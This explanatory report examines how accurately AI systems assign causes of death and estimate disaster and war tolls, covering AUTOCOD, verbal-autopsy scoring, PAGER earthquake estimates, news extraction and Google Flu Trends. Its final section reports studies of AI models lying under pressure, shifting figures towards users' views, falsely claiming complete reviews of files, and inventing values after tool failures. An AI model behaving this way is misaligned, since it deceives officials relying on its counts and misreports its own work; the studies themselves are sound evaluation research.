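In Portugal, AI has worked much better for assigning some causes of death than others. The Directorate-General of Health developed AUTOCOD, a neural network that suggests a cause from a death certificate's text almost immediately, whereas human coders finish coding a year's deaths around March of the following year. *Real-Time Classification of Causes of Death Using AI* (Pita Ferreira, Godinho Simões and colleagues, 2023) compared AUTOCOD's causes with those of human coders for 330,098 certificates from January 2016 to August 2019.

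| Group of causes | Human coders | AUTOCOD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circulatory diseases | 97,420 | 97,252 | −0.2% |
| Cancers and other tumours | 85,837 | 83,462 | −2.8% |
| Endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases | 16,430 | 19,382 | +18% |
| Blood and immune disorders | 1,334 | 1,602 | +20% |
| Congenital malformations | 494 | 246 | −50% |

AUTOCOD's total for circulatory diseases was almost exactly right because two errors cancelled out. Its sensitivity for these diseases was 91%, so it missed nearly 9,000 deaths that human coders had put in this group, and it added about as many that belonged elsewhere.

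AUTOCOD found only about 750 of the 1,334 deaths from blood and immune disorders and wrongly added about 850 others. Those 850 were a tiny fraction of the nearly 329,000 deaths from other causes, but they outnumbered the deaths it missed and made the total for this small group a fifth too high.

Pita Ferreira and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AUTOCOD would still work during a surge in deaths, when overworked doctors might write worse death certificates. Its average sensitivity, weighted by the number of deaths in each group, fell only from 88% in normal periods to 85% in the most extreme ones. They concluded that health authorities could rely on it for real-time surveillance even in those periods. That conclusion is reasonable for large groups of familiar diseases, but the data end before COVID-19, so the test doesn't show how AUTOCOD would handle a disease absent from its training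 data. The researchers also excluded maternal and newborn deaths because they had not trained the system on them.

### Measuring the accuracy of cause shares

Accuracy on individual deaths is much lower for verbal autopsies. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 11,978 interviews from six sites in India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania, and checked its answers against causes of death that doctors had certified using strict clinical criteria. GPT-5's first choice was correct for 48.6% of adults, 50.5% of children and 53.5% of newborns. The adult list had 34 causes, so the adult result is far better than guessing. Chen and colleagues put the gain over older statistical methods at 5–10%.

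Accuracy depended heavily on the cause of death and the quality of the interview. Across the sites, it ranged from 65% to 94% for maternal deaths and from zero to 65% for heart attacks. GPT-5 was correct in 49.4% of cases when the written account was under 250 characters and in 63.2% when it was over 1,000. Better interviewing might therefore improve the results as much as a better model would. The interviews date from 2007–2010 and are publicly available, so some may have been in GPT-5's training data, which would make its scores too high.

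To judge the totals, Chen and colleagues used a measure called cause-fraction accuracy:

Cause-fraction accuracy = 1 − (sum of the differences between estimated and true shares) ÷ (2 × (1 − smallest true share))

The formula ignores whether each difference is positive or negative. The denominator is the largest total error possible, which occurs if the system assigns every death to the rarest cause. A perfect set of shares therefore scores 1 and the worst possible set scores 0. Suppose three causes account for 50%, 30% and 20% of deaths, and a system estimates 40%, 35% and 25%. The differences add up to 0.20, the largest possible error is 1.60, and the score is 1 − 0.20/1.60, or 0.875.

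GPT-5 averaged 0.73 for adults across the six sites, and 0.77 after calibration, a statistical adjustment of its answers. The best older method in the comparison scored 0.71. The scale is misleading because a method can score well without extracting any information from the interviews.

Flaxman, Serina and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring causes of death in populations*, use 2,702 adult deaths, 266 of them from stroke, to illustrate the problem. They compared doctors who had read the interviews with a program that did not use the interviews and picked causes at random, in proportion to how common each cause was in a set of known cases.

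| Method | Stroke deaths correctly identified | Total stroke deaths reported |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 123 | 211 |
| Random draw from the known mix of causes | 28 | 262 |
| True number | 266 | 266 |

The random program missed almost 90% of the stroke deaths, but its total was only four short. The total was close because the known cases had a similar mix of causes to the deaths being tested. In a place with a different mix, its totals would be wrong.

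Even a program that has no information about the mix of causes, and gives every cause the same chance, scores about 0.63 on average. Flaxman and colleagues found this value by simulation and proved it mathematically. A short calculation confirms it. With J causes, the program assigns a share of about 1/J to each. If every possible true mix is equally likely and J is large, each true share is roughly 1/J multiplied by a random number from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The average distance between such a number and 1 is 2/e, or about 0.736, so the errors for all J causes add up to about 0.736. The largest possible total error is close to 2, so the score is about 1 − 0.736/2, or 0.632.

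Flaxman and colleagues proposed a corrected score that sets this kind of guessing to zero and perfect accuracy to 1:

Corrected score = (cause-fraction accuracy − 0.632) ÷ (1 − 0.632)

By this formula, GPT-5's 0.73 becomes 0.27 and its 0.77 becomes 0.38, while the older method's 0.71 becomes 0.21. GPT-5 still scores higher, but even after calibration it is less than two-fifths of the way from guessing to perfect totals.

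*Non-confirming replication of “Performance of InSilicoVA for assigning causes of death”* disputes the correction. It argues that 0.632 rests on an unrealistic assumption about the true mix of causes, and that guessing should be compared with the actual mix. The mix can greatly change the score for guessing. If all 34 causes are equally common, giving each an equal share scores a perfect 1. If one cause accounts for 70% of deaths and the other 33 share the rest equally, the same guess scores only 0.32. The corrected scores are therefore rough, but the objection does not make the raw 0.77 a valid mark out of 1. *Automatically determining cause of death from verbal autopsy narratives* also notes that guessing can often reach 0.50 or more, especially when a method uses the mix of causes in its training data.

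The calibration is another reason for caution, because it uses the mix of causes in the training data. GPT-5 listed up to five likely causes for each death, in order. Chen and colleagues gave each position in the list a weight and spread any remaining probability over the other causes, in proportion to how common those were in the training data. They chose the weights that brought the estimated shares closest to those in the training data. When they tested one site, they used the other five as training data. The adjustment improved the totals at five sites, but at Pemba in Tanzania the score fell from 0.58 to 0.53. In a district with an unusual outbreak, the adjustment could pull the estimated share of outbreak deaths back towards normal.

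### Rare causes and false positives

Totals for rare causes can be badly wrong even when a system is almost always right. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 deaths are from a rare disease, and that the system has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity for it. Specificity is the share of deaths from other causes that the system correctly leaves out of a category. The system would correctly assign 90 deaths to the disease and wrongly assign about 500 others, so it would report about 590 deaths instead of 100.

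| | True number | Reported as the rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from the rare disease | 100 | 90 |
| Deaths from other causes | 99,900 | 499.5 |
| Total | 100,000 | 589.5 |

Suppose an AI system assigns causes to 100,000 deaths, 100 of which are from a rare cause. It correctly identifies about 90 of those, but it also wrongly assigns the rare cause to 0.5% of the other 99,900 deaths, which adds about 500 false cases. It therefore reports about 590 deaths from the rare cause, nearly six times the true number, and only 15% of them are correct. With a common cause, there are fewer other deaths to misclassify and far more true cases to miss, so the two kinds of error are more likely to cancel out.

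If the operator knows the sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true share:

True share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.000895 ÷ 0.895, which equals 0.001, or 100 deaths in 100,000. The top of the fraction subtracts the false positives expected if nobody had died of the disease. The bottom corrects for missed cases and for subtracting slightly too many false positives.

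The correction is only as good as the two rates, and for rare causes it is extremely sensitive to specificity. With the same 590 reported deaths, the corrected figure changes as follows:

| Specificity used in the formula | Corrected number of deaths |
|---|---|
| 99.6% | 212 |
| 99.5% | 100 |
| 99.4% | −12 |

A change of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity can double the corrected figure or make it negative. An operator can estimate both rates from an audit sample, a random sample of cases that qualified people judge again without seeing the system's answers. But a small sample can't establish specificity this precisely. Even if both rates are known exactly, the number of false positives varies by chance, and the corrected figure in this example could easily be 50 deaths too high or too low.

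The correction also fails when sensitivity and specificity were measured in a different setting. If a system often mistakes influenza for the rare disease, its specificity will fall during an influenza epidemic, and a correction based on a normal year will leave the total too high. The formula cannot be used if sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, because it then divides by zero. The system is then as likely to report the disease in people who did not die of it as in people who did, so its count contains no information about the true number.

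The formula also cannot identify which of the 590 deaths are real, so a health department that needs to investigate them would still have to review the records. This is one reason CépiDc sends human experts the certificates for certain rare and important deaths, including certificates that mention HIV and those for maternal deaths. France recorded 201 deaths from HIV disease in 2024. If AI coded 135,000 certificates with 99.5% specificity for HIV and nobody checked the results, it would add about 670 false HIV deaths.

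## When the AI estimates casualties in a disaster, war or outbreak

In the first days after an earthquake, few of the dead have a death certificate that an AI system could code, so a relief worker who asks for the death toll gets an early estimate. Some estimates are calculated from exposure, which is the number of people in the affected area and how severely the disaster hit them. Others come from tolls that people or software have collected from news reports and social media.

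### From shaking to deaths

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs a widely used exposure system called Prompt Assessment of Global Earthquakes for Response, or PAGER. It is not a language model, but a chatbot that searches the web after a large earthquake may well repeat its figures. PAGER produces an estimate within about 30 minutes of any significant earthquake, in four steps:

1. A program called ShakeMap estimates how strongly the ground shook at each point on a grid. According to Wald (2008), it needs only the earthquake's magnitude, location and depth to start, but instrument readings, reports from the public and the size of the fault rupture make the map much less uncertain.
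2. PAGER lays the grid over a population map and counts the people exposed to each level of shaking intensity, which seismologists write in Roman numerals.
3. It multiplies the number of people at each level by a fatality rate for that level and adds up the results, as *An empirical model for global earthquake fatality estimation* (2010) describes.
4. It spreads probability around that total and reports the chance that the toll falls in each of several bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths.

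The fatality rates come from past earthquakes. *Estimating Casualties for Large Earthquakes Worldwide Using an Empirical Approach* (2009) uses a country's own record if it has had at least four fatal earthquakes since 1973. Only a few dozen countries have had that many, so the method groups the others into regions. The rates reflect how well buildings withstood those earthquakes, and they will be wrong if construction has changed since.

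An invented earthquake shows the arithmetic:

| Intensity | People exposed | Deaths per 100,000 exposed | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| VII | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 |
| VIII | 300,000 | 50 | 150 |
| IX | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,400,000 | | 1,160 |

Only 7% of the people are in the worst zone, but they account for 86% of the estimated deaths. A modest error in the map can therefore nearly double the estimate. If the fault broke further than the map shows, and another 100,000 people were in intensity IX rather than VIII, the estimate would rise to 2,110 deaths.

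### The Myanmar earthquake of March 2025

On March 28, 2025, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck near Mandalay, a city of 1.2 million people. PAGER issued a red alert, its warning of severe and widespread losses, according to USGS's *M 7.7 Mandalay, Burma (Myanmar) Earthquake*. Malay Mail (2025) reported that day that PAGER gave a 35% chance of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths. Asia Business Daily reported a later version with much more probability on higher tolls:

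| Deaths | PAGER's probability |
|---|---|
| 100–1,000 | 6% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 22% |
| 10,000–100,000 | 35% |
| More than 100,000 | 36% |

The reported toll rose for weeks but stayed within the 22% band. ReliefWeb's *Myanmar* (2025) gives 3,603 deaths in an update of April 11, and Pacific Disaster Center's *M7.7 Myanmar Earthquake* (2025) gives more than 3,800. TIEMS, an emergency-management society, cites 5,370 from Myanmar News on April 29. The highest figure, 5,456 with 538 people missing, comes from *2025 Myanmar earthquake*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, so it needs to be traced to its original source before anyone relies on it. The true toll may be higher than any of these, but it would fall in the next band only if the highest figure left out more than 4,500 deaths.

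PAGER's later version was less accurate than its first because it moved probability away from the band that held the reported toll of 5,456. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the toll by ten, its percentages closely fit a bell curve centred on about 40,000 deaths. That curve gives about a 21% chance of a toll of 5,456 or fewer, so the result does not show that the probabilities were wrong. An operator who passed on only the central figure would have given a toll about seven times too high.

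Estimates from QLARM, a second exposure system, depend heavily on the assumed rupture. In one alert, the ICES Foundation (2025) assumed a rupture nearly 400 km long that followed the line of the aftershocks, and expected 20,000 to 70,000 deaths. In another, it assumed a 250 km rupture centred on the epicentre and expected 5,000 to 33,000. USGS later mapped a surface rupture of about 460 km. The longer assumed rupture was closer to this length, but it gave an estimate further from the reported toll. Some other input, such as the strength of the buildings, must have been wrong, or many deaths went unreported.

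QLARM's initial estimate of deaths from the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey was too low, mainly because it treated the rupture as a single point. *Near-Real-Time Estimates of Fatalities Due to the M7.8 Earthquake* recalculated the toll with a long rupture and got a range that started at 76,000 deaths. At the time, the count for the whole series of earthquakes was 54,000 and still rising.

Researchers can correct an exposure-based estimate as deaths are reported. USGS has tested this for PAGER, but in *Operational Testing of an Efficient Bayesian Framework for Updating Pager Fatality Estimates*, Engler, Noh and colleagues say that finding reputable sources of loss data and deciding which updates justify a new alert are still open problems.

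### Reading tolls from the news

Language models can search for casualty reports much faster than people can. *Near-real-time earthquake-induced fatality estimation* (Wang, Engler and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that reads social media posts in several languages. A language model, given a few worked examples, picks out each claim about deaths or injuries. A second component compares conflicting claims and estimates which number is true at that moment. A third uses that estimate to update a forecast of the final toll.

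The researchers ran the system in real time on earthquakes in 2021 and 2022. It was faster than USGS staff who searched by hand, and about as accurate. Language models have improved since then, so a current one might read the posts better. But the comparison tested only how well the system reads reports. Staff and software both rely on public reports, and many posts repeat the official toll, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the toll is right.

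In *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets*, Anderson, Benítez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, answer 32 questions about newspaper articles on violence in Colombia. They started with 235,000 scanned articles from 1992 to 2022 and, for 514 of the articles they kept, checked the model's answers against the text by hand. The model got the number of victims wrong in 53 of the 514 (10.3%), the highest error rate of any question. It got the place wrong in 7 and misidentified or missed the responsible group in 18.

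The 10.3% error rate is probably too low for breaking news. Anderson and colleagues had discarded 59,380 articles that covered several events, because the model had trouble keeping the events apart. Early reports on a disaster often have the same problem, with tolls from several towns in a few paragraphs. The rate also measures how many answers were wrong, not how many deaths each was off by, so one misread massacre could distort a total more than 50 small errors.

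In 4 of the 514 cases, the scanning software had produced unreadable text and the model invented answers. The researchers then excluded texts under 500 characters, which regularly failed. An operator can guard against this in any extraction system by asking for the source sentence behind each number and rejecting any number that doesn't have one.

### The same deaths counted twice

The following invented reports concern a flood that had killed 20 people in one district by Tuesday noon, 12 of them on a bus.

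| Report | Time | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Local radio | Monday, 10:00 | 12 dead after bus is swept off bridge |
| Hospital | Monday, 18:00 | 12 bodies and 15 injured people received from the bus |
| News agency | Tuesday, 09:00 | 20 dead in the district since Monday |
| Aid group | Tuesday, 12:00 | 20 dead, 6 missing |

A system that adds up the deaths in all four reports gets 64. If it recognizes that the radio and the hospital describe the same bus, and that the agency and the aid group give the same total, it gets 32. That is still too high because the total of 20 already includes the 12 from the bus, and the system has read a cumulative toll as a count of new deaths. Only the words "since Monday" show that the toll is cumulative, and a headline may leave them out.

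Duplicates are common in real data. Anderson and colleagues labelled 2,245 of their articles by hand and found that 734 of them described just 189 events. Counting one event per article would have given 2,245 events instead of 1,700. Some databases also duplicate events before an AI system reads them. According to *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), GDELT, a large database of news events, creates several rows for each event, so its raw row counts greatly overstate the coverage.

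Software that removes duplicates can also remove real deaths. Anderson and colleagues trained a program to decide whether two articles described the same event, using the wording, places and dates. In a test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, it recognized 95% of the matches but wrongly merged 28% of the pairs that described different events. The researchers then set a stricter threshold, so that the program's share of duplicates came close to the share they had found by hand. The resulting number of events is plausible, but the program could still merge the wrong ones. In the invented flood, it could easily merge the bus accident with a landslide that killed 12 people in the next valley on Monday, and leave those 12 deaths out of the count.

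### Injured, missing and unreported people

"Casualties" usually includes the injured, and "victims" often does. GPT-4o mini returned 14 victims instead of the correct 37 for a Colombian article that reported 14 deaths and 23 injuries. An operator who needs a death count faces the opposite risk, because someone could repeat a correct count of 37 victims as 37 deaths. Counting the flood's 6 missing people as dead would raise its death count from 20 to 26, which will be too high if any of them turn up alive.

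Reports sometimes leave it unclear whether someone died. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which compiles deaths in organized violence from news and other reports, records a low, a best and a high figure for each event. According to *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024), in 9,687 events it is unclear whether one person died or was only injured or captured. For each of these, UCDP records 0 as the low and best figures and 1 as the high figure. An AI system that recorded one death each time would add 9,687 deaths to UCDP's best estimate.

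One way to keep different categories of deaths separate is to make the system fill in a field for each. *flan-t5-large · UCDP Conflict Event Extraction*, a model trained on 110,000 articles, returns deaths for each side, civilian deaths and deaths of unknown people, along with a low and a high total. The operator can then see which category the model assigned to each number, although the model can still choose the wrong one.

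An AI system cannot find unreported deaths by reading reports more carefully. After the Myanmar earthquake, an early official count gave 153 deaths, but Project HOPE's *Situation Report* (2025) noted that this count did not include official reports from Mandalay, the large city near the epicentre. A system could extract the 153 correctly and still miss nearly all of the eventual toll. The worst-hit places often lose power and telephone lines, so a low early count can be a sign of a severe disaster. Exposure estimates have an advantage here, because PAGER can estimate deaths in a city that has sent no reports.

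### Claims from a warring party

In a war, the people who report deaths often have a reason to misstate them. *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases* combines daily and cumulative reports of losses in the war in Ukraine. It finds that each side probably overstates the other's personnel losses and that Russian sources understate their own. Its model estimates the bias of each kind of source. A simple average would be pulled towards whichever side publishes more, and it would count ten news stories quoting one defence ministry as ten sources instead of one.

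Under UCDP's rules, human coders treat such claims cautiously. Suppose an army says it killed 60 rebels in a country with very little independent information. If many other sources confirm the clash but none gives a toll, UCDP records a low estimate of 0, a best estimate of 1 and a high estimate of 60. An AI system that returns "60 killed" has copied the text correctly but reported the high estimate as the best one. UCDP's caution also has a drawback, since the published version of *The underreported death toll of wars* finds that the program tends to underestimate deaths.

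The language of the question can also affect an AI system's casualty estimate. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, using the languages of both sides (Hebrew and Arabic for one conflict, Turkish and Kurdish for another). The model tended to give lower tolls in the attacker's language. GPT-3.5 is obsolete and was answering from memory, but the test is easy to repeat on a current system. If the toll changes with the language, the operator should ask for the source of each figure.

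Wording can also change who counts as a civilian. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) had models classify 1,000 events each from Nigeria and Cameroon, and compared their labels with those of Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), whose staff code events from reports. It did not test death counts. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, labelled 18.29% of battles as violence against civilians and never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. If the mislabelled battles were as deadly as the rest, about 183 of every 1,000 battle deaths would be wrongly counted as deaths in attacks on civilians.

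Adding phrases that made an armed actor sound illegitimate changed a model's label in up to 66.7% of cases in Cameroon and 34.2% in Nigeria. Warring parties often use such phrases in their statements. Two models that Muki and Owolabi trained on 81,104 ACLED events were far more stable and agreed with ACLED in 94–97% of cases, compared with 62–79% for the general models. All the models were small, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems. Muki and Owolabi conclude that current models are not ready to monitor conflicts unsupervised. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026), which uses a language model to extract disaster records from United Nations documents, also restricts its output to databases that people review and rules out operational use.

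### Google Flu Trends

An estimate can also fail because the world has changed since the developers built the system. The best-known example is Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness, not how many were dying. The CDC already published the number of visits, but with a delay of one to two weeks.

According to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, Google compared 50 million common search queries with the CDC's past flu figures and kept the 45 that matched best. Initial reports put the system's accuracy at 97%. But its training data covered only about 200 weeks, from 2003 to 2007. Among 50 million queries, many will rise and fall with flu over 200 weeks only because people make them in winter.

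When swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, Google Flu Trends underestimated doctor visits for flu-like illness for months. *Psychological AI* explains that the system had learned to expect flu in winter. Google's engineers raised the number of search queries it used to about 160, and the revised system then overestimated visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that it placed the peak of the 2012–13 season three weeks late, and *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness* reports that it overestimated that peak by more than 140%. One explanation is that news coverage led healthy people to search for flu. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

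*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the system's bad reputation is probably undeserved, because the most-cited criticism followed an anomalous season with unusually large errors. That may be a fair judgment of its average accuracy, but health officials most need early estimates in anomalous seasons, and a good average over ordinary winters would not have helped them in 2009.

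Later models gave search data a smaller role. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* used Google's estimates only for the latest few weeks, for which CDC had not yet published figures or might still revise them substantially. It used CDC data for earlier weeks. An error in the search data therefore affects only the most recent weeks, and only until official figures replace the estimates. An operator of any AI system that estimates an outbreak can check which recent weeks are estimates, and how far off the estimates were for weeks that now have official figures.

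### Why a range is more useful than one number

A relief agency has to decide what to send before anyone knows the toll. Suppose that putting a field hospital on standby costs $200,000, and that arranging one late, after a disaster with more than 10,000 deaths, costs an extra $2 million. Standby is worthwhile if the probability of such a disaster is above 10% (200,000 ÷ 2,000,000). An estimate of "about 4,000 deaths" on its own suggests that the agency can save its money. If the same estimate comes with a 25% chance of more than 10,000 deaths, standby saves an average of $300,000 after its own cost.

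Some casualty ranges come without a probability. The two QLARM alerts give a minimum and a maximum but not the likelihood that the toll falls between them. UCDP's low and high figures mostly reflect what different sources reported, and if all the sources missed the same deaths, the true toll will be above the high figure. *The underreported death toll of wars* surveyed UCDP's coders and used their answers to model a distribution of plausible tolls, which it describes as more realistic than the recorded lows and highs. If a chatbot writes "between 2,000 and 5,000", the operator should ask how likely the toll is to fall within that range and what calculation produced it.

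### Checking whether past ranges held the toll

If an AI system's 80% ranges for death tolls are well calibrated, about 80% of them will contain the true toll. To test this, the operator needs the ranges as first issued, since later versions may already use the reported deaths. The test should cover every event for which the system issued a range. Testing only famous disasters would favour events that turned out worse than expected, making the system seem to underestimate tolls more than it does.

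Chance matters a lot when there are few events. The last column below gives results that would occur less than 5% of the time if the 80% ranges were accurate and the events independent.

| Past events | Expected inside the range | Evidence that the ranges are too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5 or fewer inside |
| 50 | 40 | 34 or fewer inside |
| 100 | 80 | 72 or fewer inside |

With PAGER's bands, the operator can group similar probabilities. Of all the bands to which PAGER gave about 20%, including the one for Myanmar, roughly one in five should have contained the toll. Noting the direction of the misses also helps, because ranges that are always too low need to be shifted upwards, not just widened. The official toll used for comparison can also be too low, as it was after Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico, so a range that looks too high may be right.

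A system could pass this test by giving uselessly wide ranges, such as zero to a million deaths every time it wants to be sure of a hit. The interval score prevents this by adding a penalty for misses to the width of the range:

Score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the toll falls outside the range

Here α is the probability that the toll falls outside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, and the score is the range's width plus 10 times the distance by which it misses the toll. Lower scores are better. Because death tolls vary so much, it makes sense to measure widths and distances in powers of ten. Suppose 5,000 people died. An 80% range of 1,000 to 10,000 has a width of 1 and contains the toll, so it scores 1. A range of 10,000 to 20,000 is narrower, at 0.3, but misses by 0.3 and scores about 3.3. An operator can compare two systems that both report 80% ranges by averaging each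 system's scores over many past events.

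## Whether the system reports honestly

Comparing past ranges with actual tolls shows how often an AI system was wrong, but not why. Suppose a county collects weekly death counts from 20 hospitals, and one week only 19 of them send a return. The AI system writes, "All 20 hospitals reported, with 212 deaths." That false sentence could have at least three explanations, and each needs a different check:

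| Explanation | What happened | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake | The system counted one hospital twice because its name had two spellings | Compare the reply with the returns |
| An answer bent towards the operator's view | The official had written, "I assume everyone has reported by now" | Ask again in a new chat, without the remark |
| A statement that the system had grounds to know was false | The request to the 20th hospital came back empty, and the system filled in a number | Compare the reply with the log of what the system did |

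Researchers call it sycophancy when a system shifts its answers towards a user's view. A sycophantic answer can also be a knowing falsehood, for instance if the system agrees with the official although its own log records 19 returns.

### Asking with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and is meant to make someone accept it as true. Because it is disputed whether language models have beliefs in the human sense, the researchers treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when the prompt doesn't pressure it to say something else.

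For each test question, the researchers ask the model for a fact three times in neutral terms. They also give it a task in which the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement. Another language model extracts the answer from each reply, and software compares the answers. If the neutral answers conflict, the researchers record that the model has no belief about the fact and don't count its answer in the task as a lie.

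Suppose the official record shows 400 overdose deaths, and a model says 350 whenever someone asks neutrally. If it also writes 350 in a press release for an official who has promised a fall in deaths, it is honest but inaccurate. If it writes 250, it has lied by MASK's definition. Writing 400 would also be a lie, because a correct claim can conflict with the system's own judgment, as *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) notes.

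Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from 2024 and early 2025. Among the ten whose rates they list, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). One of MASK's six prompt types tests whether a model invents or manipulates numbers. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists it as "Fabricated Statistics". None of the six types accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies.

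The researchers wrote every pressure prompt to tempt the model into a lie, and some prompts asked for text that would mislead other people rather than the user. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often a model would lie to a health official. The scoring is also imperfect, since it agreed with manual labels in 86.4% of 150 cases. On the other hand, MASK counts only false statements, so a model that leaves out an awkward fact passes.

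Later models do much better on this test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), gives the model a MASK honesty score of 95.4%, the same as Anthropic's best earlier models. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. If Anthropic scored the test as Ren and colleagues did, the model lied in about one case in 20. But most of the MASK questions are public, so developers can train on them or on similar ones. Also, a model that resists pressure to lie may still misreport its own work.

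### How the operator's opinion can move a number

To measure how strongly a suggested number pulls a model's estimate, researchers can ask the same question twice, once with a high number in the prompt and once with a low one. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses this index:

Anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] ÷ [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

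An index of 0 means the suggestion made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to it. Suppose an official asks in two new chats how many people died from heat last summer, suggesting 100 in one and 400 in the other, and the system answers 150 and 300. The estimates differ by a factor of 2 and the suggestions by a factor of 4, so the index is ln 2 ÷ ln 4, or 0.5.

The paper calculates the index separately for irrelevant and informative numbers. A system should ignore an irrelevant number, but an official's guess may contain knowledge, so using it isn't always sycophancy. Using the guess is dangerous when the official treats the reply as confirmation, because an answer that has moved halfway towards the guess partly repeats it.

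Apparently no one has published a measurement of how much an official's stated opinion changes the death figure an AI system reports. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) presents evidence that numbers in a prompt can distort the counts models give, but the models' task was finding errors. Steinert and Kazenwadel's test on airstrike tolls is closer in subject, but it varied the language of the prompts, not the user's opinion. An operator can measure the effect by running the two-chat test on the system in use.

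How the user words a prompt matters too. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which sycophancy was substantially higher when users made statements than when they asked questions, and higher still when they wrote in the first person. "How many people died in the heatwave?" is therefore safer than "I think about 50 people died in the heatwave."

A model's written reasoning can help distinguish an answer bent to please the user from a mistake. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) searched the reasoning for sentences on which the conclusion strongly depended. It found at least one in 87% of sycophantic samples, compared with 13% of correct ones. These sentences used the word "user" ten times as often in sycophantic samples as in correct ones, where they contained more vocabulary from the subject. The absence of such a sentence proves little, because a model's written reasoning can omit what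 produced its answer.

### Claiming work that the system did not do

An AI system's false claim about its own work is easier to prove than a lie about the world, because software can record what the system did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models as agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. They asked each agent to review a set of files and report how it had reviewed them. Every set was small enough for the models to handle, and no prompt encouraged them to lie.

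| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Left files unread and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Left files unread and did not disclose it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Left files unread but claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

More than half of all runs ended in a misleading report, even though the test leniently counted a file as opened if the agent had seen one line unique to it. Among the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, with rates from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

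The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but they had warned the user. A health official can use a reply based on 12 of 20 hospital returns if the agent discloses the gap, but it is dangerous for the agent to claim it read all 20.

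These rates may not apply to ordinary requests. The test had only five scenarios. The researchers designed them to be demanding and refined them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Most involved software or technical documents, and none involved death records. A language model judged whether each report disclosed the gap.

Developers have found the same behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the model's misaligned behaviours. Anthropic measures false claims that a task is complete, and acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (agents it has given part of the work) without verifying them. Anthropic nevertheless concludes in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 that the model shows "no new concerning alignment properties". A developer's overall judgment of a model's risk therefore gives an operator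 little evidence of how accurately the model reports its work.

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes, not of all sessions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines cases in which an agent admitted that a claim was false or unsupported after a user challenged it, and compares the claim with the agent's records. That comparison is essential because a sycophantic system might also withdraw a true claim when a user objects.

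Agents that do research can also report invented results. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a test in which coding agents produced "fabricated or invalidated" experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. Invalidated results can come from honest errors, so the share of cases with invented results may be lower.

### When a hospital sends nothing

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what a model does when a tool returns nothing usable. They had the model request an exact value, such as a patient's latest haemoglobin result, and made every tool call fail. They counted a reply as dishonest if it stated a value without warning that it was unreliable, or gave a false reason for not stating one. Overall, 14.1% of replies were dishonest, but the rate depended almost entirely on how the tool failed. The middle column gives equivalents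 for a hospital return.

| What the tool returned | Equivalent for a hospital return | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| An error or timeout message | The hospital's server reports a fault | 0% |
| A redacted value | The hospital withholds a small count for privacy | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | The death count is unreadable | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | The file contains last month's count | 18.6% |
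| Data without the required field | The file has no column for deaths | 14.0% |
| An empty result | The hospital has sent nothing | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | The file ends too early | 3.5% |

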